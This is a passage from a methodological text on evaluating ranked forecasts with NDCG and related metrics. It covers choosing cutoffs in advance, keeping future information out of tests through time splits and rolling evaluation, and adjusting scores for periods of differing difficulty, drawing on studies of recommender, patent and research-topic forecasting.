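The two findings are compatible. Valcarce and colleagues measured how consistently a score separates methods, whereas the search study measured whether the right list gets the higher score. NDCG@100 could be very stable and still favor a forecaster whose hits are mostly beyond rank 5, where they don't help the lawyer with time for five classes. Testing more firms, or more forecast dates, would make NDCG@5 more reliable without changing what it measures.

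### Reporting several cutoffs

An evaluator who picks K after seeing the results can make almost any forecast look better. These are the scores for the battery maker's list:

| K | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@K | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.559 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.762 |

Someone selling the forecast would prefer K = 1, and a competitor would prefer K = 3.

Even when one forecaster wins at every cutoff, the size of its lead can vary. EDGPAT had the best score on the physics data for all three measures and all four cutoffs. Zou and colleagues give its "improvement" over the best other method, but they divide the difference by EDGPAT's own score. For recall@10, the difference between 0.1634 and 0.1428 is 12.6% of EDGPAT's score. The usual calculation divides by the other method's score, which gives 14.4%. These are all the leads on that basis:

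| Measure | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 14.4% | 16.3% | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| NDCG | 3.6% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Hit rate | 4.7% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

One could truthfully report EDGPAT's lead as 3% or 16%, depending on the metric and cutoff. The lead is largest at K = 20 for recall and at K = 30 for NDCG, so no single cutoff gives the largest lead on both metrics.

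To avoid this problem, the evaluator should choose one main measure and one main K before seeing any outcomes, and write down the reason. For the lawyer, the evaluator might choose NDCG@5 because the lawyer can study five classes. The evaluator can add a deeper cutoff, such as 50, to check stability, but should label it as secondary from the start. If the two cutoffs lead to different conclusions, the evaluator should still use the main one to answer the lawyer's question, and should report the difference.

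The evaluator should also plot every forecaster's scores over a wide range of K on one graph. For A and B, the graph would show that A has the higher NDCG up to K = 5 and B from K = 6, which is more useful than naming a single winner. The graph should include a note on how many relevant items the entities have, such as the median and the share of entities with more than K of them. Otherwise, a reader could mistake a fall like PersonalTOP's between K = 10 and K = 20 for a loss of hits.

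## Keeping future information out of the test

Choosing K in advance doesn't help much if the forecaster has already seen part of the outcome. *Leakage* is the use of information that was not available at the forecast date to make a forecast or tune the method behind it. It is usually accidental. Evaluators usually test forecasts on an archive that already contains the outcomes, so a mistake in dividing the archive can reveal some of them to the forecaster.

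### One date for everyone, or each user's last item

The simplest safeguard is a *global time split*, which divides the archive at the same date for every entity. The forecaster learns only from events before that date, and the evaluator scores its lists against events after it. Straccamore and colleagues divided their patent data this way.

Tests of recommender systems often use *leave-one-out* instead. The evaluator hides each user's last item, trains the model on everything else, and checks whether the model ranks the hidden item highly. This keeps each user's own history in order, but users' last items have different dates, so the model can train on other users' data from years after the item it is tested on.

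Suppose Anna watched her last film in March 2014, Ben used the same service from 2012 to 2018, and Carla joined in 2016. Leave-one-out hides only the last film each of them watched. Many recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which suggests to one user what similar users have chosen. Anna and Ben watched the same older films, and Ben and Carla watched the same newer ones, so the model learns that Anna's tastes are close to Carla's. It may then suggest a 2017 film as Anna's next choice in March 2014. With a global split at 1 March 2014, the model would have only the start of Ben's history and no data on Carla.

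Sun (2025) argues in *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?* that the usual definition of the recommendation task leaves out the time of the recommendation. Once the definition includes a time t, the model may learn only from interactions up to t and recommend only items available by t. Under leave-one-out, every user has a different t, so each would need a separate training set and candidate set. Even a simple list of popular films can leak future information, because counting views over the whole training set can recommend films to a user that became popular only after that user left.

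Leaky splits have been common in published research. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 85 papers from leading venues between 2017 and 2019. About 54% split the data at random, 28% used leave-one-out, and only 12% split at a point in time. Random splits are worse than leave-one-out because they don't keep even a single user's history in order. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) still listed leakage through time among four common faults.

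### How much leakage changes the scores

Ji and colleagues measured the effect with ten years of data from each of four sources: MovieLens film ratings, Yelp reviews of local businesses, and Amazon ratings of music and electronics. They chose users whose last interaction was in year five and trained four widely used models to predict it. They trained the first version of each model on years one to five, then added one more year of data for each later version, up to year ten. The test items stayed the same.

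All four models recommended items that didn't exist yet. When NeuMF, a neural model, was trained on all ten years of Yelp data, 5,205 of the 61,860 slots on its lists (8%) went to businesses that had not yet received their first review. A future item can't be a hit, so it wastes a slot and lowers the score. Other information from the future can raise the score, so the net effect can be positive or negative. NeuMF's NDCG@20 on Amazon music rose by 40% to 90%, depending on how many later years were in its training data. On Yelp, the NDCG@20 of SASRec, a model that uses the order of a user's choices, fell by up to 29%.

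The order of the models changed too. On Amazon electronics, SASRec had the lowest hit rate of the four models when the later years were excluded and the second highest when they were all included. Removing future items from the finished lists wouldn't solve the problem, because the model has also used later events to rank the items that remain.

These percentages don't measure the effect of future information alone, because the later versions also had more training data. For Amazon music, the training set grew from about 18,000 interactions to 114,000. The first version also had some leakage, since it trained on all of year five, including events after many of the test items. But no forecaster working in year five could have had the extra data, so the higher scores are misleading whatever caused them.

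In *Methodological and Extrinsic Challenges in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Liu (2025) compares leave-one-out with a global split, using nine models that predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. Under the global split, the test item was each user's first item after a common date, and users with no items after that date were used only for training. Because the global split leaves less training data, Liu also repeated leave-one-out with some training data randomly removed, so that the two training sets were about the same size.

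| Dataset | Fall in NDCG@10 from leave-one-out to a global split | Fall when training sets are of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| Beauty (beauty products) | 78.3% | 69.8% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 53.1% | 14.2% |
| Steam (games) | 16.5% | 2.6% |

The smaller training set explains most of the fall on Yelp and Steam, but little of it on films and beauty products. The test users also differ, since the global split tests only people who came back. Under leave-one-out, those returning users had much lower scores than the users who left. Liu attributes this gap to leakage, because more of the training data comes after the last items of users who left early. However, returning users may also be harder to predict for other reasons. Scoring the same users under both splits would help separate the two explanations.

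The split also affected which model looked best. On Steam, the worst of the nine models under leave-one-out was the best under the global split. On most of the datasets, a general recommender that ignores the order of a user's choices beat all nine models designed to use that order. *Time to Split* (2025) also found that the split can change the ranking of such models.

### Rolling evaluation

A single global split avoids this leakage, but the result may depend on the split date. For example, a forecast made at the end of 2019 would have been scored on 2020, a very unusual year. The length of the outcome window is also hard to choose, because a short window may contain too few events for a reliable score, while a long one tests a model on conditions that have changed since its training.

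*Rolling evaluation* repeats the test at several dates. For the battery maker and other firms, it could work like this:

1. Train the forecaster on patents up to the end of 2017.
2. Ask for a ranked list for each firm and fix the lists before revealing anything from 2018.
3. Reveal the 2018 patents and score the lists.
4. Add those patents to the training data, update the forecaster, and ask for the 2019 lists.

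The cycle repeats until the data runs out. Each year's patents serve first as outcomes and then as training data, so the forecaster can keep learning without seeing an outcome before forecasting it. The developer can tune a setting for the 2019 forecasts using the 2018 scores, which are already known by then.

*RecNextEval* (Ng, Khoo and Sun, 2026) provides software that enforces this sequence for recommender systems by holding the data and releasing it to the model in stages. In the paper's example, the model first receives interactions from January and February. The software then requests three predictions for March, two for one user and one for another, giving the time of each request but not the item. Once the model submits its predictions, the software scores them and releases all the March interactions. The model then updates itself and receives the requests for April.

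A third user first appears in March. The evaluator can require a prediction for this unknown user in March or wait until April, when the model has some history to use. The evaluator has a similar choice for unknown items. Leaving out unknown users and items makes the task easier, so the evaluator should report whether the test included each of them.

RecNextEval averages the results in two ways. The *macro average* gives each window equal weight, so it describes a typical window. The *micro average* gives equal weight to each user's score in each window, so it describes a typical user's result. If 100 users have a mean NDCG of 0.40 in March and 900 users have a mean of 0.20 in April, the macro average is 0.30 and the micro average is 0.22.

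Ng and colleagues demonstrated the software on a small set of film ratings, with a first forecast date of 25 September 1997 and seven test windows. They compared three simple methods, two of which ranked films by popularity. Hit rates varied from window to window, and the popularity methods remained competitive. The demonstration shows that the software works, but it doesn't test modern recommenders. Many of those would need redesigning to learn in stages, and repeated training takes more computing time.

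The software's requests contain some information about the future, because they cover only users who were active in the window and include the time of each interaction. This is reasonable for a website that makes a recommendation when a user arrives, but in a patent forecast it would reveal which firms were going to file. The evaluator should instead request a list for every firm that qualified on the forecast date.

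### A benchmark that gave out answers early

Data in date order can still leak if the test program releases it too soon. Wang, Qu and colleagues found this in the Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB), a widely used set of tests for models of changing networks, in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026). They audited four tasks, all scored by NDCG@10. A method ranks a country's trading partners, the music genres a user will play, the Reddit forums a user will post in, or the cryptocurrency tokens a user will trade.

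The benchmark calls each outcome a *label*, which grades every candidate by its share of an entity's activity in the outcome window. If a user spends 60% of the window listening to jazz and 40% to folk, those shares are the gains. After scoring a forecast, the test program passes the label to the forecasting method, which can use it for later forecasts. Rolling evaluation follows the same sequence, which avoids leaking future information only if the outcome window has ended by the time of the next forecast.

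The audit therefore gives every label two times. The *query time* is the forecast date, when the method must predict the label. The *availability time* is the earliest time by which all the activity in the label has taken place, which is the end of the outcome window. A fair test has to meet two conditions:

- every interaction the method has received is from before the query time
- every past label it has received has an availability time no later than the query time.

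The three daily tasks (genres, forums and tokens) broke the second condition. According to the benchmark's documentation, a label covered the week starting on its date. To check this, Wang, Qu and colleagues compared the labels with users' interactions on each day from eight days before the label's date to eight days after it. A user has a label only if they were active in the outcome window, so if a label covers a single day, every labelled user must have been active on that day. For forums and tokens, all labelled users were active five days after the label's date, and fewer than 75% were active on each of the other days. The researchers confirmed in the program that created the labels that each one covered a single day.

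The genre labels also covered a single day, but that day overlapped two calendar days in the interaction data, possibly because of a time-zone conversion. To be safe, the researchers treated the labels as available only from the end of the second day.

The test program released each label immediately after scoring it, about five days before the day it described had even begun. Consider a forum forecast dated 10 March, which has to predict activity on 15 March:

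| | Newest label the method has | Day that label describes | Days before the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | Dated 9 March | 14 March | 1 |
| Corrected test | Dated 4 March | 9 March | 6 |

A method meant to forecast nearly a week ahead could therefore use what happened the day before the target. Correcting the documentation wouldn't fix this, and even labels that did cover a week would leak, because the program released them daily.

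The trade task broke the first condition. Its data gives only the year of each trade flow, and the query time of each forecast is the year being forecast. The test program requested the forecast only when it reached an interaction with a later date. By then, it had given the method all of that year's trade flows, 19,126 on average. The label is each partner's share of those flows, so a simple counter that added them up reproduced the label exactly and scored 1.000.

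### What changed after the correction

Wang, Qu and colleagues wrote a corrected version that withholds interactions from the query time onward and releases each label only once it becomes available. They used the same rules in training, tuning and testing. If they had corrected only the test, a model trained to rely on early labels would have been tested without them, and the drop in its score would have overstated the effect of leakage.

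On the trade task, the counter fell to 0.855, matching a persistence forecast that repeats the previous year's shares. A weighted blend of simple averages of past trade fell from 1.000 to 0.863, as did a blend that also used past labels. The best methods were therefore only 0.008 better than persistence, though the earlier scores had made the task look completely solved. The test covered only three years.

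This table shows NDCG@10 for the daily tasks, before and after the correction. NAVIS, the leading published method, learns how much to weight different parts of an entity's past. It can use past labels or the interactions themselves.

| Method | Genres | Forums | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence forecast | 0.357 → 0.311 | 0.369 → 0.308 | 0.430 → 0.362 |
| Moving average of past labels | 0.509 → 0.476 | 0.559 → 0.531 | 0.508 → 0.451 |
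| NAVIS using past labels | 0.527 → 0.501 | 0.569 → 0.549 | 0.513 → 0.439 |
| NAVIS using interactions | 0.520 → 0.520 | 0.552 → 0.552 | 0.444 → 0.444 |
| Blend of simple averages of both | 0.542 → 0.530 | 0.580 → 0.561 | 0.513 → 0.454 |

Methods that used only past labels lost 3% to 17%. Persistence forecasts lost the most, 13% to 17%, because they repeat only the newest label. Methods that used only interactions were almost unaffected.

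After the correction, NAVIS scored higher with interactions than with past labels on all three daily tasks, reversing the earlier result. The lead was 0.020 on genres, 0.003 on forums and 0.005 on tokens. The two smaller leads held in all three training runs, although this doesn't show whether they would hold in another period. On tokens, the ordinary moving average beat both versions.

Earlier studies had found that simple methods using past labels often beat neural networks that learn from interactions, and had tried to explain this by how the networks were designed and trained. The audit suggests that much of the advantage of past labels came from a flaw in the test. It included only one learned method, so the effect on others is uncertain. The comparison may also favour the simple blends, because the researchers refitted the blends' weights for the corrected test but kept NAVIS's published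 settings.

The correction also changed which history was useful. When a method has data up to the day before the target, recent activity is a good predictor. With a gap of nearly a week, the best methods averaged past activity over about a week or more. A developer using the original benchmark could therefore have chosen a model that relied on too short a history.

Some of the leaks hardly mattered. The program processes interactions in batches of 200, so on the daily tasks a method also received about 90 to 110 interactions from up to 2.3 hours after the query time. The target day was about five days away, and removing these interactions changed the scores of two simple counters by at most 0.0002. A leak's importance depends on how much it reveals about the outcome, and the number of leaked records is a poor guide to that.

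### Publication delays and revised archives

Information often arrives later than the availability time in the TGB audit, which marks only when the events have happened. Patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after the first filing. On 31 December 2020, a rival of the battery maker could not have read most applications first filed after June 2019. If an evaluator splits a patent archive by filing date, the forecaster gets about a year and a half of documents that were still secret. For a forecast made by an outsider, the evaluator should split by publication date.

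Later revisions can also leak into old records. Suppose a country's first published trade figures for 2015 showed a revealed comparative advantage of 0.98 in a product, and a revision two years later raised this to 1.02. The product belongs in the candidate set for a forecast dated 2016 because the country didn't yet appear to be an exporter, but using the revised figures would remove it. Patent records have a similar problem because offices sometimes reclassify old patents under codes that didn't exist when the firms filed them. The evaluator can use revised figures to decide what happened in the outcome window, but the forecaster should have only the version available on the forecast date.

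Future information may enter a test even when the evaluator uses an unchanged copy of an old archive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, studied search systems that find tables and documents for analysts and keep a memory of earlier searches. If an evaluator restores the document collection to a past date but keeps a memory built from the complete search log, the system will search old documents using what it learned from later queries.

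To measure the effect, the researchers ran each query with two versions of the memory. One contained only earlier searches, and the other could also include later ones. Both versions used the same documents, ranking method and limit on memory entries. Across three datasets, two query orders and two search methods, allowing later searches raised recall@100 by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Most of these tests used artificial query orders. With real dates, on five technical topics, the gain was 2.7 points.

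In the main tests, the memory made the results worse than having no memory. Access to later searches hid 33% to 48% of this harm. For example, if the memory lowered recall by 10 points, a test with that access would show a loss of only 5 to 7 points, and a company might decide to keep the memory for other reasons.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three dates for a memory like this: when a document entered the collection, when the system observed a search, and when someone built the memory file. Only the first two determine whether the test is fair. A file built today can be valid if every entry has an observation date and the evaluator filters by it. Building the file before the test doesn't make it valid, because it may still contain searches made after some of the forecast dates.

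### What a language model already knows

A language model's training text can bring future information into the test, even if every document in the test is from before the forecast date. In the citation test by Cao and colleagues, for example, a recent language model ranked papers published between 2005 and 2020, and its training text may have included later discussions of the most famous ones. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't remove the information about them from the model.

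In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem by further training language models on text that included recommendation data. Data from the same domain as the test inflated the scores, while data from other domains lowered them. Subtracting a standard amount therefore can't correct a score affected by leakage.

The most reliable way to keep future information out of the test is to use outcomes from after the model's training text ends, including any text used for later fine-tuning. If the model can search the web, its search tool also needs to return only pages from before the forecast date, as they appeared then. A drop in the score after the training text ends is a warning sign of leakage but not proof, because the later period may be harder to forecast.

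### Checks an evaluator can run

One way to check for leaks is to replace everything after the forecast date with random data and rerun the whole process, including training and tuning, with the same random seed. The ranked lists should be identical to the originals. If any of them change, later data is reaching the forecaster. This test can't detect revised records or a language model's background knowledge, because neither is in the part of the archive that changes.

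To check for future information, a test can save the latest date among the interactions, labels and memory entries available to each forecast. For labels, the date should be when they became available, since the date printed on them may be wrong, as it was in TGB. Zhou and colleagues also calculate the share of the memory entries used that came from the future, and treat a run as invalid unless that share is exactly zero.

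Counting the listed items that didn't exist on the forecast date can reveal a leak. Even one such item shows that future information entered the test, but finding none doesn't show that the test is clean. In Ji and colleagues' film data, one model trained on five extra years, with millions of later ratings, put only four future items in more than 63,000 places.

Very simple methods can help expose leaks, so every test should include a counter and a persistence forecast. If a counter gets a perfect score, as in the trade task, the answer is probably among the inputs. A less obvious leak may show up when the evaluator delays the inputs. On the forum task, holding labels back for three days removed about 90% of the persistence forecast's inflated gain. A large drop is a reason to check the dates, but it doesn't prove there is a leak, because recent data can be useful for legitimate reasons.

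To test the date filter, you can run a second version that has full access to later data and compare it with the version that is supposed to be clean. If the two produce identical lists, the filter may not be working. If only the memory or only the labels differ between the versions, the gap in their scores also measures how much that one leak affects the score.

**Checking the saved data.** A dated copy of the archive is worth keeping, along with a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. The TGB audit found that the program returned raw transaction amounts the first time it loaded the token data after a download, but returned their logarithms on later loads. Two people could therefore run the same code on the same download and give their forecasters different inputs.

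## Why scores move when the forecaster has not changed

Even with no leaks, a forecaster that uses the same method every year can have an NDCG@10 of 0.15 in one year and 0.63 in the next. Some periods are easier to forecast than others, and some only look hard because the record of what happened is still incomplete. Even the score of a random ranking, which never has any skill, varies a lot between periods.

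### What a random ranking scores

Suppose an entity has N candidates, R of them are relevant, and each relevant item has a gain of 1. In a random order, every place has a probability of R/N of holding a relevant item. The expected DCG@K is therefore R/N times the sum of the first K discounts. The ideal DCG@K is the sum of the first K discounts or the first R, whichever is smaller. Dividing one by the other gives:

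expected NDCG@K = R/N, if R is at least K

expected NDCG@K = (R/N) × (sum of discounts to rank K) / (sum of discounts to rank R), if R is less than K

With 500 candidates and K = 10, the expected NDCG of a random list is 5/500 × 4.5436/2.9485, or 0.015, if five items are relevant, and 50/500, or 0.100, if fifty are. This table shows the expected values of three scores for a random list of ten.

| Relevant items among 500 | NDCG@10 | Precision@10 | Recall@10 |
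|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.020 |

Going from one relevant item to ten only about doubles the chance level of NDCG@10, because the ideal DCG rises too. Beyond ten, the ideal DCG stays constant, so the chance level grows in proportion to R. The chance level of recall stays at 0.020 because a random list of ten contains 2% of the candidates and so, on average, 2% of the relevant ones.

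Karmaker and Feng (2022), in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*, derive a general version that also covers graded outcomes by replacing R/N in the expected DCG with the average gain of all the candidates. They calculated the chance level for 10,000 queries from MSLR-WEB30K, a public web-search dataset with about 119 documents per query. The level varied widely and was between 0.5 and 0.6 for many queries. High levels are likely when an earlier filter has removed most of the irrelevant documents.

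The chance level for a whole period is the mean of the entities' chance levels. Putting the average R into the formula gives a different answer. If half the firms have 1 relevant class among 500 and half have 19, the mean chance level is 0.024, while the formula gives 0.020 for the average R of 10.

### More relevant items, or more candidates

A skilled forecaster's score also depends on R. For example, suppose a model scores a relevant candidate above an irrelevant one 80% of the time, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. With 500 candidates, its expected NDCG@10 is about 0.15 when five are relevant and 0.63 when fifty are. Its precision@10 rises from 0.09 to 0.60, but its recall@10 falls from 0.18 to 0.12, because ten places can hold at most a fifth of fifty relevant items. Depending on the metric, an evaluator could report a large improvement or a decline, although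 the model separates the two groups equally well in both cases.

Base rates can change this quickly in real data. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, tests a program that picks a list of twenty research topics each year from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The test compares the number of papers on a topic in the year before the list with the number in the third year after it. A topic succeeds if the number at least triples and reaches 100, and fails if it falls by 30% or more. Among all the topics tracked, 3.6% failed after the 2017 list date and 15.8% after the 2022 one, while the share of successes halved. Twenty topics drawn at random would have included an average of 0.7 failures in 2017 and 3.2 in 2022.

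The candidate set changes too, for example when a patent office adds classes or a shop adds products. If N doubles from 500 to 1,000 and R stays at five, the chance level of NDCG@10 halves from 0.015 to 0.008. The effect on a skilled forecaster depends on how plausible the new candidates are. Suppose an entity's only relevant item is at rank 4, below three wrong ones. If the new candidates are as plausible as the old ones, about six wrong items will rank above it, and the entity's NDCG will fall from 0.431 to about 0.333. If the new candidates are obviously wrong, the score won't change.

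N and R often grow together. If N doubles to 1,000 and R doubles to ten, the base rate is still 1%, but the chance level falls from 0.015 to 0.010 because the ideal list is longer. So when R is below K, the chance level can change even if the base rate doesn't.

Many forecasters first make a shortlist and then rank it, so the base rate also depends on the shortlist. Over six yearly lists with 120 places in total, random picks from all the topics Gracia tracked would have included 1.8 successes on average, and random picks from the program's shortlist would have included 26.7. The program found 85, although Gracia developed it with these outcomes already known. Comparing 85 with 1.8 measures the shortlist and the ranking together, and either could get better or worse from year to year.

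### Longer windows and more distant ones

A longer outcome window gives events more time to happen, so R goes up. Suppose a rival extends the battery maker's window to the end of 2022, and the firm enters four more classes in the second year. Two of them, electric vehicle drives and cables, ranked 2 and 5 on the original list, and the other two were outside the top ten.

| | Window of one year | Window of two years |
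|---|---|---|
| Relevant classes | 4 | 8 |
| Precision@10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Recall@10 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| NDCG@10 | 0.689 | 0.704 |
| Chance level of NDCG@10 | 0.012 | 0.015 |

The list is identical in both columns. Precision makes the forecast look much better, recall makes it look worse, and NDCG hardly moves.

Distance is the time between the forecast date and the start of the window. A longer distance can lower a score even if R and N, and therefore the chance level, stay the same. Suppose firms keep using 90% of their patent classes from one year to the next and don't return to the ones they drop. A persistence forecast that lists ten of a firm's current classes then has an expected precision of 0.90 for the following year and 0.59 (0.9⁵) for the fifth year.

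An evaluator can create this decline by accident. If a developer trains a model once, on data up to 2015, and the evaluator scores it on each year from 2016 to 2020, the gap between the training data and the test year grows from one year to five. A reader may conclude from the falling scores that firms have become less predictable, when only the gap has grown. Retraining the model before each test, as in rolling evaluation, keeps the gap constant.

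### Different entities, and a past that repeats itself

An average can fall even if the forecaster improves for every kind of entity. Suppose a forecaster's mean NDCG is 0.20 for small firms and 0.60 for large ones, and the test has equal numbers of each, so the overall mean is 0.40. A year later, the two means have risen to 0.25 and 0.65, but small firms now make up 80% of the test, so the overall mean falls to 0.33. The mix can shift like this even if the eligibility filter stays the same, because different firms may pass it each year.

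*AssayBench* shows how much the mix of entities can change between periods. Its entities are laboratory screens, which are experiments that switch genes off or alter their activity to find which ones affect a cell. Of the screens published before 2021, 70% measured whether cells grew and survived, compared with 13% of those published after 2021. The share concerned with infections rose from 3% to 32%. The candidate sets also shrank, from an average of 15,188 genes tested per screen to 11,126.

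This most affects methods that rely on repetition. One simple method in the benchmark ranks genes by how often they were hits in earlier screens of the same kind. It did surprisingly well, but much of its success came from the growth and survival screens, where the same essential genes keep turning up. As those screens become rarer, its average score could fall even if it predicts each kind of screen as well as before.

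The same entities can also repeat more of their old classes in one period than in another. If old classes count as relevant, the battery maker had 38 relevant classes out of 643 in 2021: 34 of its 43 old ones and four new ones. A persistence forecast had an expected NDCG@10 of 34/43, or 0.79. If the firm had instead used only 22 of its old classes and entered 16 new ones, there would still be 38 relevant classes and a chance level of 0.059, but the same forecast would have an expected score of 22/43, or 0.51. The number of relevant classes alone therefore doesn't show how hard the task is.

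### Outcomes that are not yet on record

Recent periods often look worse because some of their events have not yet reached the database. The forecaster may have named the right item, but the evaluator counts it as a miss.

One example is AUGUR, a program that forecasts new research topics in computer science. Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2018) tested it against a list of 1,408 topics that appeared between 2000 and 2011. The program looks for clusters of existing topics that are increasingly studied together, on the theory that such clusters give rise to new fields. From papers published between 1998 and 2002, it picked out a cluster that included search engines, metadata and the World Wide Web. Semantic search, or search based on what the user means, appeared as a topic in 2003.

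A new topic counts as having appeared once it has five papers. Its "ancestors" are the 25 older topics most closely tied to it in its first five years. A forecast is correct if its cluster overlaps enough with the ancestors of a topic that appeared in the next two years. For the scores below, the shared topics had to make up about a tenth or more of all the topics in the two groups combined.

The precision and recall come from *Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs* (2021). The number of topics to find is the sum of the yearly counts in *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019), a thesis on AUGUR.

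| Forecast year | New topics to find | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 343 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 2001 | 437 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 2004 | 375 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2005 | 194 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 2006 | 87 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 2007 | 39 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 2008 | 24 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 2009 | 17 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

AUGUR's precision fell from 0.84 to 0.09 in five years, while the number of topics to find fell from 375 to 17. AUGUR was also making more forecasts (the thesis's figures imply about 75 clusters in 2006 and 143 in 2009), so more clusters had far fewer topics to match. The apparent recovery in recall, to 0.76 in 2009, reflects only 13 topics found out of 17.

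Gracia says AUGUR's developers attribute the lower recent scores to topics that had not yet appeared in the reference list. The thesis, however, calls the reasons for the shortage of new topics uncertain. It says the shortage is "probably" due to missing data and a real decline is hard to believe, but it also notes that the number of papers in the database kept rising. It treats the results after 2006 as unreliable.

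The way the evaluators built the list may have contributed. They kept only topics in an existing catalogue of computer science, and a new field can take years to enter a catalogue. They also needed five years of papers to identify a topic's ancestors, so for a topic that appeared in 2011 they needed papers up to 2015. A complete record of the outcomes therefore took much longer than the two-year forecast window.

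The thesis also reports that almost 72% of the clusters that matched no new topic formed new links or strengthened old ones in the following year, compared with 79% of those that did match. This suggests that many of the apparent misses reflected real activity. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to randomly chosen groups of topics, since links may have been growing throughout computer science.

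### Missing outcomes don't affect every score equally

The 18-month delay in publishing patent applications affects the outcomes as well as the information available to an outside forecaster. If an evaluator downloads all published applications at the end of 2022, the download will cover first filings up to about June 2021. The outcomes for 2019 and 2020 will be nearly complete, but half of 2021 will be missing.

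If the battery maker entered two of its four classes in the first half of 2021, only those two will be in the download. The score then depends on which two they are. With capacitors and carbon materials, at ranks 1 and 4, NDCG@10 is 0.877. With alloys and ceramics, at ranks 7 and 38, it is 0.204. Averaging over all six possible pairs gives:

| | Complete record | Two of the four classes missing at random |
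|---|---|---|
| Precision@10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Recall@10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| NDCG@10 | 0.689 | 0.541 |

Expected precision halves because half the hits have disappeared, but expected recall is unchanged because the number of relevant classes has halved too. In practice, the missing events may not be a random half. If databases record large, well-known developments first, early results will favour a forecaster who is good at predicting those.

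Missing outcomes can also change which firms the average includes. A firm whose only new class is still unpublished looks idle, so a program that excludes idle firms will drop it. Once its application is published, the firm will return and the average will change again.

### Giving every period the same time to mature

The remedy is to score every period the same length of time after its outcome window ends. For the patent forecasts, the evaluator could wait 18 months, plus some time for the database to be updated. The evaluator could then score the 2021 forecasts no earlier than the second half of 2023.

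The evaluator should apply the same limit to older periods. If the 2019 outcomes include every late addition up to 2023 but the 2021 outcomes stop after 18 months, the older period still has an advantage. Each record therefore needs both the date of the event and the date it became public.

If the result can't wait, the evaluator can score each of the three years using the data available 12 months after its window closed. Each year would then include only about the first half of its filings. The scores would be comparable, but they would measure forecasts of early filings rather than of the whole year.

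Gracia tests every list by the same rule three years later, once PubMed has finished indexing that year's papers. Six lists are now sealed with a dated digital fingerprint that can reveal any later change. Five are due to be judged in early 2029 and one in early 2030.

Waiting the same time after each period gives equally complete records only if records arrive at a steady pace. A backlog at a patent office could leave one year's records 95% complete after 18 months and another's 80% complete. The evaluator can check this by counting how many of an older period's events were on record after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. Three months after June 2025, PubMed had 97.9% of the papers it later held for that month, so most of its records arrive quickly.

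Late records can alter the forecasts as well. When Gracia reran the same program for 2025 on updated data, it returned the same twenty topics but put eight of them in different positions. Precision@20 would be the same for both lists, but NDCG@20 could differ. The evaluator should score the list the forecaster fixed at the time, not a later reconstruction.

### Plotting the score against the task

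A simple check is to calculate the average R, N and base rate for each period and plot the score against each. If the score rises and falls with one of these, the task may have changed more than the forecaster. For AUGUR, a plot of precision against the number of new topics would show the problem. All forecasts with more than 340 topics to find had a precision of at least 0.77, and all those with fewer than 90 had 0.43 or less.

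Servia-Rodríguez, Huberman and Asur (2014), in *Deciding what to display*, ran a numerical version of this check on Twitter posts from five news accounts. Every minute, their method ranked the posts from the past hour by how useful they were likely to be to readers in the next minute. Usefulness depended on a post's age and its number of retweets. NDCG averaged 0.97, and its correlation with the number of posts was −0.06, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. They concluded that the method's accuracy didn't depend on how many posts it had to rank.

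That conclusion applies to a very easy version of the task. A post's age a minute from now is known in advance, and its retweet total rarely changes much in a minute, so the scores were close to 1 and had little room to vary. When the researchers used the number of retweets each post received in the next minute, the average NDCG fell to 0.76 and varied about four times as much. They give no correlation for this harder test. They also scored the whole list, whereas a cutoff of ten would have made the score more sensitive to the number of competing posts.

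A correlation can also be near zero because two effects cancel out. A busy day may have more posts competing for the top places, which lowers the score, and more good posts to fill them, which raises it. Plotting the score against N alone would then show no trend, so the evaluator should also look at R and the base rate.

With only five or six periods, almost anything that rises steadily will appear related to the score. Comparing entities within one period provides many more data points. If firms with many relevant classes also have higher scores than other firms in the same year, a rise in R is a plausible explanation for a better average the next year. This comparison isn't proof, because firms that enter many classes may be easier to forecast for other reasons, such as longer patent histories.

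The plots should also include the distance to the outcome window and the share of each entity's past items that occurred again. The battery maker's R, N and base rate would be the same whether it used 34 or 22 of its old classes. Only the share that recurred, 79% or 51%, would explain why the persistence forecast did so much worse with 22.

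## Putting different periods on a common footing

A plot can show that one year was easier to forecast than another, but it doesn't adjust the scores for that difference. An evaluator can adjust them by subtracting the score a random list would have received, comparing the forecaster with others scored in the same period, or scoring the same entities in every period. Each method corrects for a different part of the difficulty.

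### Subtracting the chance level

*Chance-adjusted NDCG* is the share of the distance from a random ranking to a perfect one that the forecaster covered:

chance-adjusted NDCG@K = (NDCG@K − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

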